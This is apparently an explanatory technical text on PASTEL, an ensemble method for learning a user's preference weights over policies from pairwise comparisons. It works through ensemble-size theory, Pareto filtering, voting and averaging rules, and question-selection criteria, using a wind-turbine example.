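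Each candidate's random starting point has to keep influencing it. In the regression, this influence comes from the term Σ₀⁻¹θ₀, which acts like an extra observation that differs between candidates. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) explain that without such a term, an ensemble of neural networks trained only on noisy or resampled data may learn to predict zero reward everywhere if the agent has received no reward so far, even in places it has never visited. They add a random, untrainable function to each network so that their predictions still differ where there are no data.

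Comparisons need a different kind of noise, because adding a random number to a 0 or a 1 doesn't produce another valid answer. One option is to let each candidate skip some answers at random. Osband and colleagues do something similar in reinforcement learning, where each network has a 50% chance of including any given experience in its data. Suppose the operator chooses G over E, and the candidate (0.6, 0.4) skips the answer while (0.4, 0.6) is updated on it. Their weights on power are then 0.6 and 0.372, which are farther apart than before. This can't happen under PASTEL's formula with suitably small steps.

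Skipping answers would not be enough if the learning rate stayed constant, because each candidate would oscillate separately and the spread would level off. It would be better to store all the answers and refit each candidate from scratch, with its own random selection of answers and a pull towards its own starting point. With four weights and at most 40 answers, this is a small calculation compared with an evolutionary search. The spread would still only approximate the posterior, since the exact result requires a linear model with normally distributed noise. A system could also draw candidates from the posterior by simulating a Markov chain.

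### How many candidates are enough?

Even perfect draws from the posterior represent it poorly if there are only a few. If three candidates were independent draws from a normal distribution, their standard deviation along any one direction would be less than half the true value about 22% of the time. With ten candidates, this would happen 1.3% of the time.

A spread that is too small can reinforce itself if the system uses the spread to decide how much to learn from new data. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this problem in the ensemble Kalman filter, which combines a model's forecasts with noisy measurements and can use the same method of adding separate noise to the data. The filter's covariances match the exact ones only as the ensemble grows without limit. A small ensemble can underestimate the uncertainty in its forecasts, which leads the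 filter to give new measurements too little weight and eventually to stop responding to them. A common remedy is to widen the ensemble artificially. PASTEL avoids this feedback loop because it doesn't set its learning rate from the spread.

The most precise results on ensemble size come from work on linear bandits. In each of the T rounds of a linear bandit problem, the system picks an action with a known feature vector and receives a reward equal to the action's utility under an unknown θ, plus noise. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws one θ from the posterior in each round and takes the best action for that θ. Ensemble sampling avoids computing the posterior by picking one of its N candidates at random and taking the best action for that candidate.

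Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) proved in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* that an ensemble size of order d log T is enough to keep regret from growing faster than d^(3/2) √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of reward weights and T is the number of rounds. This bound matches the standard guarantee for Thompson sampling, and it implies that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T increases.

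The main danger is that every candidate underrates the best action. The system would then never take that action and never collect the data to correct the mistake. Janz and colleagues show that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the candidates deviate far enough in every direction and in every round to prevent this. For a single direction, the chance of failure falls exponentially with N. The number of directions to check in the proof grows exponentially with d, so N has to grow in proportion to d. The factor log T arises because the set of directions has to be finer as the data accumulate.

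They also proved that an ensemble can be too small to work. Suppose the available actions are all the vectors of length 1 or less, and the number of candidates N is at most half the dimension d. Every action then points in the direction of one of the candidates, so what the system learns from it can move them only within the span of their starting vectors. For some θ of length 1, there is a probability of at least one half that at least half of its squared length lies outside that span. In that case, the best possible reward per round is 1, but the system can never earn more than about 0.71 on average, however long it runs.

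This failure depends on the actions following the candidates. In one of Lu and Van Roy's experiments, the reward came from a single artificial neuron with 100 unknown weights, and the system chose among 100 fixed actions. An ensemble of only 10 candidates did better than the best-tuned version of a simple method that occasionally acts at random, and 50 candidates reduced the loss per round much further.

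Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, lowered the sufficient ensemble size to the order of d log d + d log log T. Their algorithm keeps all past data but draws fresh noise for every candidate whenever the accumulated information in some direction has doubled since the last refresh. Between refreshes, the shape of the ensemble changes only a limited amount, so the proof can use a coarser set of directions. In a test with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm used 178 candidates, compared with 553 for the earlier method. Regret was comparable, and running time fell by about 30%.

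These results took nearly a decade. Lu and Van Roy's original paper claimed to prove that the ensemble need only grow logarithmically with T, but Qin and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. It compared ensemble sampling with the actions Thompson sampling would take given the ensemble's history, and treated these as the actions it would take on its own. Qin and colleagues proved the first valid bound, but matching Thompson sampling under it takes about KT/d candidates with K actions. With 50 actions, 10 features and 2,000 rounds, that is 10,000 candidates, or five for every round.

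Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, reduced the ensemble size to order d log T, but their regret bound was worse by a factor of about d. Lee and Oh removed that factor in 2024, but their ensemble had to grow with the number of actions, which can be exponential in d. Lu and Van Roy had conjectured in 2017 that the ensemble might only need to grow in proportion to d log d instead of with the number of actions, and Hwang and Oh's result comes close to that.

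### PASTEL's three candidates

PASTEL's experiments use N = 3 candidates for d = 4 weights. Three is more than d/2, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. PASTEL also wouldn't get stuck in the same way, because its questions come from the feature vectors of trees, which can point outside the span of the candidates.

The sufficient sizes are much larger than three. The next table applies the two formulas from Hwang and Oh's test to a problem of PASTEL's size, with the failure probability δ again set to 1/T.

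| Setting | d log(T/δ) | d log d + d log log T + log(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Oh's test (d = 30, T = 10,000) | 553 | 178 |
| PASTEL's features with 20 questions (d = 4, T = 20) | 24 | 13 |
| PASTEL's features with 40 questions (d = 4, T = 40) | 30 | 15 |

These formulas leave out the constants in the proofs, which are very large. With the constants included, the theorem of Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári requires 2,000 × d log(T/δ) candidates, or about 48,000 for four features, 20 rounds and δ = 0.05. The theorem also uses a deliberately wide ensemble to ensure enough exploration, with candidates spread more than 350 times as widely as the matching posterior. It guarantees low regret, but not that the spread accurately measures uncertainty.

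The theorems also describe a different procedure, in which the system receives a numerical reward in every round and one randomly chosen candidate selects the action. PASTEL learns from comparisons, and all its candidates help select the questions and take part in the final vote. Regret adds up the losses from every round, but a poor policy in one of PASTEL's questions does the user little harm because only the final recommendation counts. Hwang and Oh list one result, by Sun and colleagues (2025), for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. But it still concerns rewards for single actions, and its ensemble has to grow with the number of actions. None of this theory shows that three candidates are too few for PASTEL, whose candidates did move towards the simulated users' true weights before levelling off.

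A simpler geometric reason to want more candidates is that three points lie in a plane, so three candidates can differ along at most two independent directions. With four weights, that leaves at least two independent directions in which they don't differ at all. Suppose the candidates are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2). All three give the same value to the fourth feature, and to raising the first three features by equal amounts. If two policies differed only in one of these ways, the ensemble would show no uncertainty about which the user prefers, even before the first question. Updates can change which directions these are, but at least two always remain. For the candidates to differ in every direction, there must be at least five of them.

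The compute needed for the evolutionary searches is a reason to keep N small, but updating the vectors takes almost none. A system could therefore keep 15 or 50 candidates to measure uncertainty and run searches for only three of them, chosen to be far apart.

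## How the candidates rank Pareto-optimal policies

After the last question, PASTEL must recommend one policy from its pool, but the remaining candidates may still rank different policies first. It could take a vote among the candidates, choose the policy with the highest average utility across them, or choose the policy whose lowest utility under any candidate is highest. These rules can produce three different recommendations from the same pool. However, some policies are poor enough that PASTEL can discard them without using the candidates.

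### The Pareto filter

Before each question, PASTEL drops every policy that another policy dominates. Milani and colleagues reason that users have limited time, and that repeatedly choosing a clearly superior policy reveals little about how users trade off one feature against another.

The turbine's policy C has features (8, 4), and the dominated policy has features (7, 3), so C's utility is higher by 1 for any weights that add up to 1. With β = 1, an operator who cares almost only about power chooses C with probability 0.73, and so does one who cares almost only about durability, so the answer is no evidence of which operator gave it. PASTEL's update would add the same small amount to both weights of every candidate, leaving the differences between candidates unchanged.

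Some dominated policies make slightly better questions. C has the same durability as a policy with features (2, 4) and six more points of power. An operator with weights (0.9, 0.1) chooses C with probability 0.995, and one with weights (0.1, 0.9) chooses it with probability 0.65, so the answer carries some information. But with β = 10, both probabilities are above 0.99 and the answer carries almost none. In PASTEL's experiments, the filter improved the results slightly.

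Someone has to decide, before the filter runs, which direction of each feature is better. This is easy for reward, but less so for the flag that records whether a CartPole tree ever tests the cart's position. Suppose two trees have the same reward, depth and number of leaves, and only the first tests the position. If the filter treats a flag of 1 as better, it drops the second tree. A user who distrusts the position sensor would want that tree, but PASTEL would never show it. Even if the user's answers pushed the candidates' weights on the flag below zero, the filter would still remove the trees those candidates rank higher.

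A more cautious filter would remove fewer policies by letting one tree dominate another only if both had the same flag. A designer can build this filter by entering the flag twice, once with each sign.

### How many policies survive

Milani and colleagues note that with two features, the Pareto front often grows logarithmically with the number of policies n. The number of pairs PASTEL has to consider for each question then falls from order n² to order log² n. But PASTEL's experiments use four features, and each extra feature makes dominance rarer. If the features are independent, one random policy beats another on all d features with probability 1/2ᵈ.

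For a large number of policies n and a fixed number of independent features d, the expected size of the Pareto front is approximately (log n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!, as Ilienko and Jin (2026) recount in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. This approximation can be far too low for pools of realistic size. With 1,000 policies and ten features it gives 99, but Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009) report an exact figure of 765 in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*.

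Fronts are even larger when features trade off against each other, growing roughly as n^(1−1/d). The table shows the results of Chen and colleagues' exact formulas for 1,000 random policies. In the last column, a policy's features can't add up to more than a fixed total, so a high score on one leaves less room for the others.

| Number of features | Front size, independent features | Front size, features that trade off |
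|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 55 |
| 4 | 76 | 496 |
| 6 | 270 | 863 |
| 10 | 765 | 997 |

PASTEL's features fit neither column exactly. Shallow trees tend to have few leaves, which shrinks the front, but larger trees can often earn more reward, which enlarges it. With four features and 1,000 policies, the filter would leave 2,850 pairs to consider in the first column and 122,760 in the second, compared with 499,500 without it. The saving disappears as features are added. Ilienko and Jin prove that with independent features, the filter stops removing anything once the number of features d is well above 2.9 log n, where n is the number of policies. For 1,000 policies, this threshold is about 20 features, where the filter removes about one policy on average.

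A system can also use the user's answers to drop policies that are not best under any weights consistent with those answers. Several policies usually remain, so the system still needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Votes, averages and worst cases

Suppose the turbine's candidates are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The first two weight power far more heavily than durability, and the third does the opposite. Each candidate's vote goes to the policy with the highest utility under that candidate's weights. The table gives the utility of each of the four original policies under each candidate, and the results of the three rules.

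| Policy | Features | θ = (0.9, 0.1) | θ = (0.8, 0.2) | θ = (0.1, 0.9) | Votes | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (8, 4) | 7.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| D | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A wins the vote by two to one. C has the highest average because it is a close second under the first two candidates and much better than A under the third. D has the best worst case, since its utility is 5.5 whatever the weights are.

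The rules pick different policies here because the candidate vectors are far apart. With the closer candidates (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), the rules all pick C: it gets two of the three votes, the highest average (6.0) and the best worst case (5.6).

A vote for first place doesn't record how the other options rank. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), a method from decision analysis, keeps this information. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes SMAA as drawing many possible weight vectors, ranking the options under each, and recording how often each option takes each position. An option's share of first places equals its share of the vote.

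We can also use the full record to calculate each option's expected rank, which is its average position. In the turbine example, A is first twice and last once, so its expected rank is 2.0. C is second twice and third once, for 2.33, while D has 2.67 and B has 3.0. A still wins, but C is now close behind, whereas C and D both had zero votes in the vote. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) describes the best options as those that sometimes reach the first positions and almost never the lower ones. A doesn't fit that description because it is last once.

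### Averaging is the same as using a point estimate

Write θ₁ to θ_N for the N candidates and θ̄ for their average. Under a linear utility, a policy's average utility is

(f · θ₁ + … + f · θ_N) / N = f · (θ₁ + … + θ_N) / N = f · θ̄

The first step works because a policy's utility is the sum of its features times the weights, and its features are the same for every candidate. The three candidates in the table average to (0.6, 0.4), which gives C a utility of 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 6.4, the same as its average utility in the table. This holds for every other policy too.

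Averaging therefore ranks the policies the same way as the point estimate (0.6, 0.4). *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which presents a method for inferring what a designer wanted from an imperfect reward function, points out that maximizing expected reward discards the uncertainty the system represents. An ensemble can change the ranking only through a rule other than averaging, such as voting or taking the worst case. The ensemble may still have helped earlier by producing more varied policies and better questions.

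The average vector can also be unlike any of the candidates. C is the best of the four policies when the weight on power is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and none of the three candidates has a weight in that range. Choosing C can still be reasonable, because it gives the operator the highest expected utility if each candidate is equally likely to be right.

### Candidates of unequal length

The identity holds for candidates of any length, but longer candidates have more influence on the average. Suppose the third candidate is three times as long, (0.3, 2.7) instead of (0.1, 0.9). It ranks the policies in the same order as before, so the vote doesn't change. The average utilities become 6.7 for A, 10.0 for B, 9.3 for C and 9.2 for D, and B goes from last place to first.

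The policy selected by the worst-case rule also changes, to C. The third candidate now gives C a utility of 13.2, so C's worst case is the 7.2 it gets from the second candidate, which is higher than D's worst case of 5.5.

A candidate's length describes only how consistently the operator answers, so neither change reflects what the operator wants. PASTEL's update can change the lengths, so a system that averages utilities or compares worst cases should first rescale each candidate, for example so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1.

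### Policies that no linear weights select

D got no votes, and adding more candidates would not have helped, because no linear weights make it the best policy. If the turbine runs C 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its average features are (5.6, 5.8), which are both better than D's. Whatever the weights, the better of B and C scores at least as high as that mixture, so it beats D.

Policies like D are common. In *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) studied random points with two independent, uniformly distributed features. They proved that for large samples, linear weights select on average between half and five sixths of the points on the front. In their simulations, the share was close to 0.7. It can be far lower if the front curves inwards, because linear weights can then miss every point along a stretch of it.

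A user with a linear utility loses nothing if the system never recommends D, because B or C is always better for that user. The worst-case rule selects D only because it is uncertain which of the two is better. Modelling a user who wants a balanced result for its own sake requires a nonlinear utility. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) mentions thresholds as one option for choosing among policies already learned. If the operator required at least 5 points on each feature, only D of the four policies would qualify.

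If the operator accepts mixtures, D is unnecessary even for a cautious system. Running C 70% of the time gives a utility of at least 5.6 under all three candidates. Hayes and colleagues explain that random mixtures of the policies that linear weights select can replace the rest of the front. They also warn that mixtures aren't always acceptable, since patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random.

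### PASTEL's vote

In the text of their paper, Milani and colleagues give every candidate an equal vote and break ties at random. Their pseudocode instead calculates each policy's utility under every final candidate and returns the policy with the highest estimated utility, but it doesn't specify how to combine the utilities into one estimate. In the turbine example, averaging them would recommend C, whereas voting would recommend A.

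Ties are a concern with three candidates, particularly because PASTEL runs a separate search for each one. In the earlier example with the candidates (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), these searches produced E, F and G. Each candidate ranks its own tree first, so the vote is a three-way tie and PASTEL would choose at random. But F has the highest average utility, 6.25 compared with 6.0 for the other two. Its lowest utility across the candidates is also much better, at 6.2 compared with 5.3 for E and 5.4 for G. If the operator's true weights were (0.6, 0.4) and PASTEL drew G, the operator would get a utility of 5.4 when 6.7 was available.

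Similar policies can also split the vote. Suppose the candidates are again (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and a search adds a policy with features (9.9, 0.6), almost identical to A. Its utility is 8.97 under the first candidate, just below A's 9.0, and 8.04 under the second, just above A's 8.0. A, its near-copy and B now have one vote each, so B, which had lost by two votes to one, has a one-in-three chance of winning. This could easily happen with evolutionary search, which produces many small variations on good trees. Adding the near-copy doesn't change which policy has the highest average or which has the best worst case.

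### Which rule to use

If the candidates are independent draws from the posterior, a policy's share of the vote estimates the probability that it is the best one available. Voting therefore suits a user who wants the best policy and gets little value from one that is almost as good. Voting is also unaffected by multiplying a candidate vector by a positive constant or shifting a feature's zero point. But most users care how much they lose when the system is wrong, and voting doesn't account for that loss.

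Averaging over the ensemble makes sense when mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) contrast a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor with a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road. The robot can act on its average estimate, but the car should treat the object as a hazard.

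A pure worst-case rule can be too cautious even for the car, which might never merge onto a busy motorway. Brown and colleagues therefore score a policy by a blend:

score = λ × average utility + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average utility over the least favourable outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The blend is ordinary averaging when λ = 1 and counts only the bad outcomes when λ = 0. In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and the cost of leaving old parts in place was low on average but occasionally very high. The system never replaced parts with λ = 1, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values gave up a little average performance for a large improvement in the bad cases.

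Brown and colleagues used 2,000 sampled reward functions, so the worst 1% contained 20 of them. With three equally likely candidates, the worst 1%, 5% or 30% all come from the least favourable candidate, so CVaR at these levels equals the worst case. The blend still works for the turbine, where it selects D when λ is below 0.55 and C when λ is above 0.55. But one badly placed candidate can determine the entire cautious part of the score, which is another reason to keep more than three candidates.

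Worst-case rules are also sensitive to constants added to features, as *Inverse Reward Design* explains. Adding a constant to a feature raises every policy's utility by the same amount under any one candidate, so it doesn't affect votes or the ranking by averages. But the amount differs between candidates, so the worst-case choice can change. If the turbine's software scored power from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, B's utility would be 10 under all three candidates, and B would replace D as the worst-case choice. If the software shifted the durability scores instead, the choice would be A.

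The remedy is to compare policies with a meaningful reference point. Suppose the operator already runs C. Each alternative is worse than C under its least favourable candidate, A by 3.4, B by 6.6 and D by 2.1, so the system would keep C. Under this version of the rule, the system replaces the existing policy only with one that is better under every candidate. Brown and colleagues similarly measure a policy's performance relative to a human demonstrator's.

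Caution about unfamiliar trade-offs also rules out some good options. *Inverse Reward Design* notes that a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava.

In some applications the choice of rule may matter little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares six rules for combining the scores of five AI judges, including the mean, the minimum and a score with a penalty for uncertainty. On 120 test prompts, no other rule selected output that was detectably better or worse than the mean's selections. But those judges were all meant to measure the same quality. Candidates for a user's weights can represent people who want opposite things, as in the turbine example, which makes the rules more likely to rank policies differently.

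### Showing the votes to the user

The system can show users how the candidates disagree as well as recommend a policy. Milani and colleagues propose a table that lists every policy on the Pareto front with its features and its score under each candidate, and highlights the selected policy. Plots below the table show each candidate's direction for every pair of features. Users can see which policy each candidate ranks highest, and limiting the table to the Pareto front keeps it short enough to read, at least when there are few features.

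For the turbine, the table would show that two candidates rank A first, and that the third, which ranks B first, puts nine times as much weight on durability as on power. An operator who finds that weighting absurd can see that the case for B is weak, while one who finds it plausible has a good reason to answer more questions before accepting A. The recommendation alone would not show that the choice depends on this weighting.

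SMAA offers a similar explanation through a central weight vector, the average of all the sampled weights that put an option first. Pelegrina and Pelissari describe this as an inverse perspective, because it starts from an option and shows the weights that would justify it. If the weight on power is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, B is first in 43% of cases, A in 33%, C in 24% and D in none. The central weight on power is 0.21 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.83 for A. The operator can read C's central weight as "choose C if power and durability matter about equally", without having to state any weights. The three candidates happened to miss the possible users who would rank C first, who are a substantial group.

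Users can misread the weights in such displays if the features are on different scales. Milani and colleagues warn that interpretable tools can give people a false sense of understanding. A unanimous vote among PASTEL's candidates could do the same, since they can agree long before the answers justify it.

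## Choosing which two policies to show the user

Even after the Pareto filter, PASTEL may have thousands of possible questions, and the user will answer only a few dozen. Active learning chooses each question for the information its answer should bring. Of the 21 interactive evolutionary algorithms that Quadt and colleagues list, only three use active learning, and eight pick their questions at random. Three of those eight keep a set of utility functions that they could have used to find better questions. However, the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests active selection on language models, suggests that random choice may be a stronger competitor than it sounds.

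### Query by committee

Suppose half of a system's candidates predict that the turbine's operator will prefer E to G, and the other half predict the opposite. Either answer shows that half the candidates were wrong. If every candidate predicts E and the operator chooses E, the system learns very little. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Query by Committee*. Each committee member is a weight vector drawn at random from all those that fit the answers so far. The system looks for a question that splits the committee evenly, asks it, and draws a new committee that fits the new answer too. With a large committee, each answer halves the volume of possible weights, which provides one bit of information, the most that an answer to a two-way question can provide on average.

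A guessing game illustrates the benefit of choosing questions that halve the remaining interval. A player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above some value. With two features, the turbine operator's questions have the same form. Comparing C with D tests whether the weight on power, w, is above 0.375, and comparing E with G tests whether it is above 0.5. If the system picks these thresholds at random, most soon fall outside the interval that could still contain w, so their answers are already known. After ten error-free answers, the remaining interval averages 1/6 in length with random thresholds and about 1/1,000 with repeated halving.

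Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for a perceptron, which classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum, just as an error-free user with a linear utility compares two policies. The error fell exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chose them, but only as an inverse power of that number when they were random. However, a committee of two did hardly better than random questions until there were more questions than weights.

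All of this assumes that the answers contain no errors. Suppose the system has narrowed w down to between 0.49 and 0.51. Comparing E with G would halve that interval, but their utilities differ by at most 0.13 within it. With β = 1, the operator would choose E with a probability between 0.47 and 0.53, so the answer would provide almost no information about w. A system that keeps halving the possibilities eventually asks questions that the user can't answer reliably.

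### PASTEL's cosine rule

Milani and colleagues credit query by committee with the idea of keeping several candidates, but PASTEL chooses its questions differently. For every pair of policies and every candidate, it calculates two hypothetical updates, one for each answer the user could give. It then measures the cosine similarity of the two updated vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. PASTEL averages this number over the candidates and shows the user the pair with the lowest average. The reasoning is that if the two answers would move a candidate in very different directions, the outcome must be uncertain.

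The update formula shows what this score measures. As before, x is the feature vector of the first policy minus that of the second, α is the learning rate, and p = σ(θ · x) is the probability that a user with weights θ would choose the first policy. The two updated vectors are

if the user chooses the first policy: θ + α (1 − p) x

if the user chooses the second policy: θ − α p x

Subtracting one vector from the other leaves αx, because p cancels. For a given pair of policies, the two vectors are therefore the same distance apart however confident the candidate's prediction is. The prediction only affects how much of that distance lies on each side of θ.

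The cosine depends on the angle between the two vectors. When the updates are small compared with the candidate, this angle is roughly α |x⊥| / |θ|, where x⊥ is the part of x at right angles to θ, and so

1 − cosine ≈ (α |x⊥| / |θ|)² / 2

PASTEL's rule thus favours two policies whose features are far apart in a direction at right angles to the candidate. When x is at right angles to θ, the two policies have the same utility under that candidate. Seung and colleagues mention an earlier method by Kinzel and Ruján that also constructs its questions at right angles to the current weights. For a moderate number of questions, it was only slightly less accurate than their committees, and it found the questions much faster.

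With the candidate θ = (1, 0) and a learning rate of 1, the predicted probability is one half for both a pair with x = (0, 1) and a pair with x = (0, 0.2). For the first pair, the updated vectors are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine similarity is 0.6. For the second, they are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine similarity is 0.98. PASTEL therefore ranks the first pair, which has the larger difference, well above the second.

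That preference has some justification, because a larger difference makes the user's leaning easier to detect. If the user's true weights are (1, 0.5), the user chooses the first policy with probability 0.62 when x = (0, 1) but only 0.52 when x = (0, 0.2). But whether a difference is large depends on the units.

Since 1 − cosine grows with the square of the difference, a gap of 100 leaves between two CartPole trees counts roughly 10,000 times as much as a change in the flag. Unless PASTEL rescales the features, its questions will mostly be about the tradeoff between reward and number of leaves. A user who cares a lot about the flag may rarely be asked about it.

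Large differences can also make the rule do the opposite of what it is meant to do. With θ = (1, 0), a learning rate of 1 and x = (5, −0.1), the candidate gives the first policy a probability of 0.993. If the user chose the second policy, the update would overshoot and move the candidate to about (−3.97, 0.10), which points in almost the opposite direction. The cosine similarity is then close to −1, the lowest possible score, for a question whose answer is nearly certain under the candidate. With a difference of 500 leaves, a learning rate just over 0.002 can have the same effect on a candidate of length 1.

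### Disagreement between candidates

Replacing the single candidate in the worked example with three identical copies leaves the average cosines at 0.6 and 0.98. A point estimate would give the same scores, so PASTEL's rule doesn't measure disagreement between candidates. It is closer to what *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures* (2017) calls expected model change, which favours the question whose answer would change the current model the most.

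The most direct measure of disagreement is the variance in the probability each candidate gives to the user choosing the first policy. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), disagreement within an ensemble is the most common measure for reward models built from neural networks. That paper uses the variance of the predicted choices instead of the probabilities, which is cruder because two candidates with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as completely opposed.

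To see how PASTEL's rule and the variance rule differ, suppose the turbine's policies have a third score, for quietness, and the candidates are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The next table shows both rules' scores for three possible questions, using a learning rate of 0.02. PASTEL's rule favors a low cosine, and the variance rule favors a high variance.

| Question | Policies (power, durability, quietness) | Probability of choosing the first policy, by candidate | Average cosine | Variance |
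|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud or quiet | (6, 6, 1) or (4, 4, 9) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.962 | 0 |
| Power or durability | (8, 2, 5) or (2, 8, 5) | 0.77, 0.50, 0.23 | 0.962 | 0.048 |
| Power or durability, smaller gap | (6.5, 3.5, 5) or (3.5, 6.5, 5) | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.991 | 0.014 |

PASTEL's scores for the loud-or-quiet question and the larger power-or-durability question are nearly equal, because the feature differences have the same length and are nearly at right angles to the candidates. But the answer to the loud-or-quiet question can't be evidence for one candidate over another, so that question's variance is zero.

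Which score is more useful depends on why all three candidates put a weight of 0.2 on quietness. If they converged on that weight after many answers about noise, asking again would waste the operator's time. If they merely started there, the system has less evidence about quietness than about any other trade-off, and the variance rule would skip the one question that tests it. If PASTEL's update has made the candidates identical, every question has a variance of zero, whereas PASTEL's own rule would still select questions with large contrasts.

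### The range over all consistent weights

If the user's answers contain no errors, the system can consider every weight vector that fits them instead of an ensemble. For each pair of policies, it finds the lowest and highest utility difference across these vectors. If both have the same sign, the same policy is better under every vector, and the question scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the highest difference minus the lowest. With a linear utility, finding each extreme is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

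After the operator has preferred C to D and C to A, w lies between 0.375 and 0.667. Asking about C and A again scores zero. For A and B, the difference in utility ranges from −2.5 to 3.3, so the score is 5.8. The score is 4.1 for B and C, and 3.8 for E and G.

A wide range doesn't guarantee an even split. If every w in the interval is equally likely, comparing E with G splits the possibilities 43% to 57%, and comparing B with C splits them 18% to 82%. Query by committee would select E and G, but the range rule selects B and C because some of the consistent weights give C a much higher score than B. The range rule also depends on the size of the feature differences, as PASTEL's rule does.

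### EARS: variance and range in use

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses both the variance and the range. Its method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), learns reward weights without running any policy, which is useful when trials are slow or dangerous. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and agree on a small set of features and their likely ranges. For pandemic lockdowns, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions.

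EARS then generates many hypothetical outcomes in each round by drawing a value for each feature from its range, and asks about the pair with the highest uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by the variance across an ensemble of ten neural networks if it assumes noisy answers, and by the range if it assumes error-free answers. EARS uses the ensemble only to choose questions. At the end, it fits a single linear weight vector to all the answers and bases its recommendation on that point estimate.

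Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on lockdown rules, insulin dosing and control of a fleet of self-driving cars, with two target reward functions for each. They measured how similarly the learned and target rewards ranked 500 trajectories, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). EARS with 2,000 noisy answers scored much higher than a language model asked to write the reward function directly in cases where the language model did badly. On an insulin task that put the patient's health first, EARS scored 0.74, while the language model scored 0.27 with a realistic description of the goals and 0.21 with a very detailed one. EARS scored somewhat lower where the language model did well. On an insulin task that also counted the cost of treatment, EARS scored 0.71, while the language model scored 0.79 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the very detailed one.

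Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't compare the variance and range rules with random choice among the invented outcomes, so these results don't show that the rules choose good questions. EARS generally needed no more answers than either of two methods that learned from randomly chosen pairs of real trajectories. But those methods also used neural networks instead of a linear reward, and real behaviour instead of invented outcomes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing questions well. The answers also came from the target reward function or a language model rather than from people, and few users would sit through 2,000 comparisons.

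One of their experiments reveals a weakness of choosing by disagreement. When EARS skipped the discussion and used the simulator's raw variables as features, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first insulin task and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the ensemble disagreed most about variables irrelevant to the goal, so EARS used its questions on those. The same could happen to a turbine system whose designer included many features the operator doesn't care about.

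### Information gain

A question can leave the system uncertain for two reasons. It may not know the user's weights, or the user may be nearly indifferent. Only the first kind of uncertainty is worth paying to remove, and information gain separates the two. It is the amount by which the answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about the weights. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that N sampled weight vectors give to the first policy, and let p̄ be their average. The gain in bits is

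information gain = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)) / N

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p. It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. *Beyond Labels* (2026) treats this formula as a form of query by committee, since it rewards disagreement between sampled vectors. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, read it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's own.

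In the table, the loud-or-quiet question has an information gain of 0, because the system's 1 bit of uncertainty comes entirely from the operator's indifference. The power-or-durability question yields 0.15 bits, and the version with a smaller gap yields 0.04.

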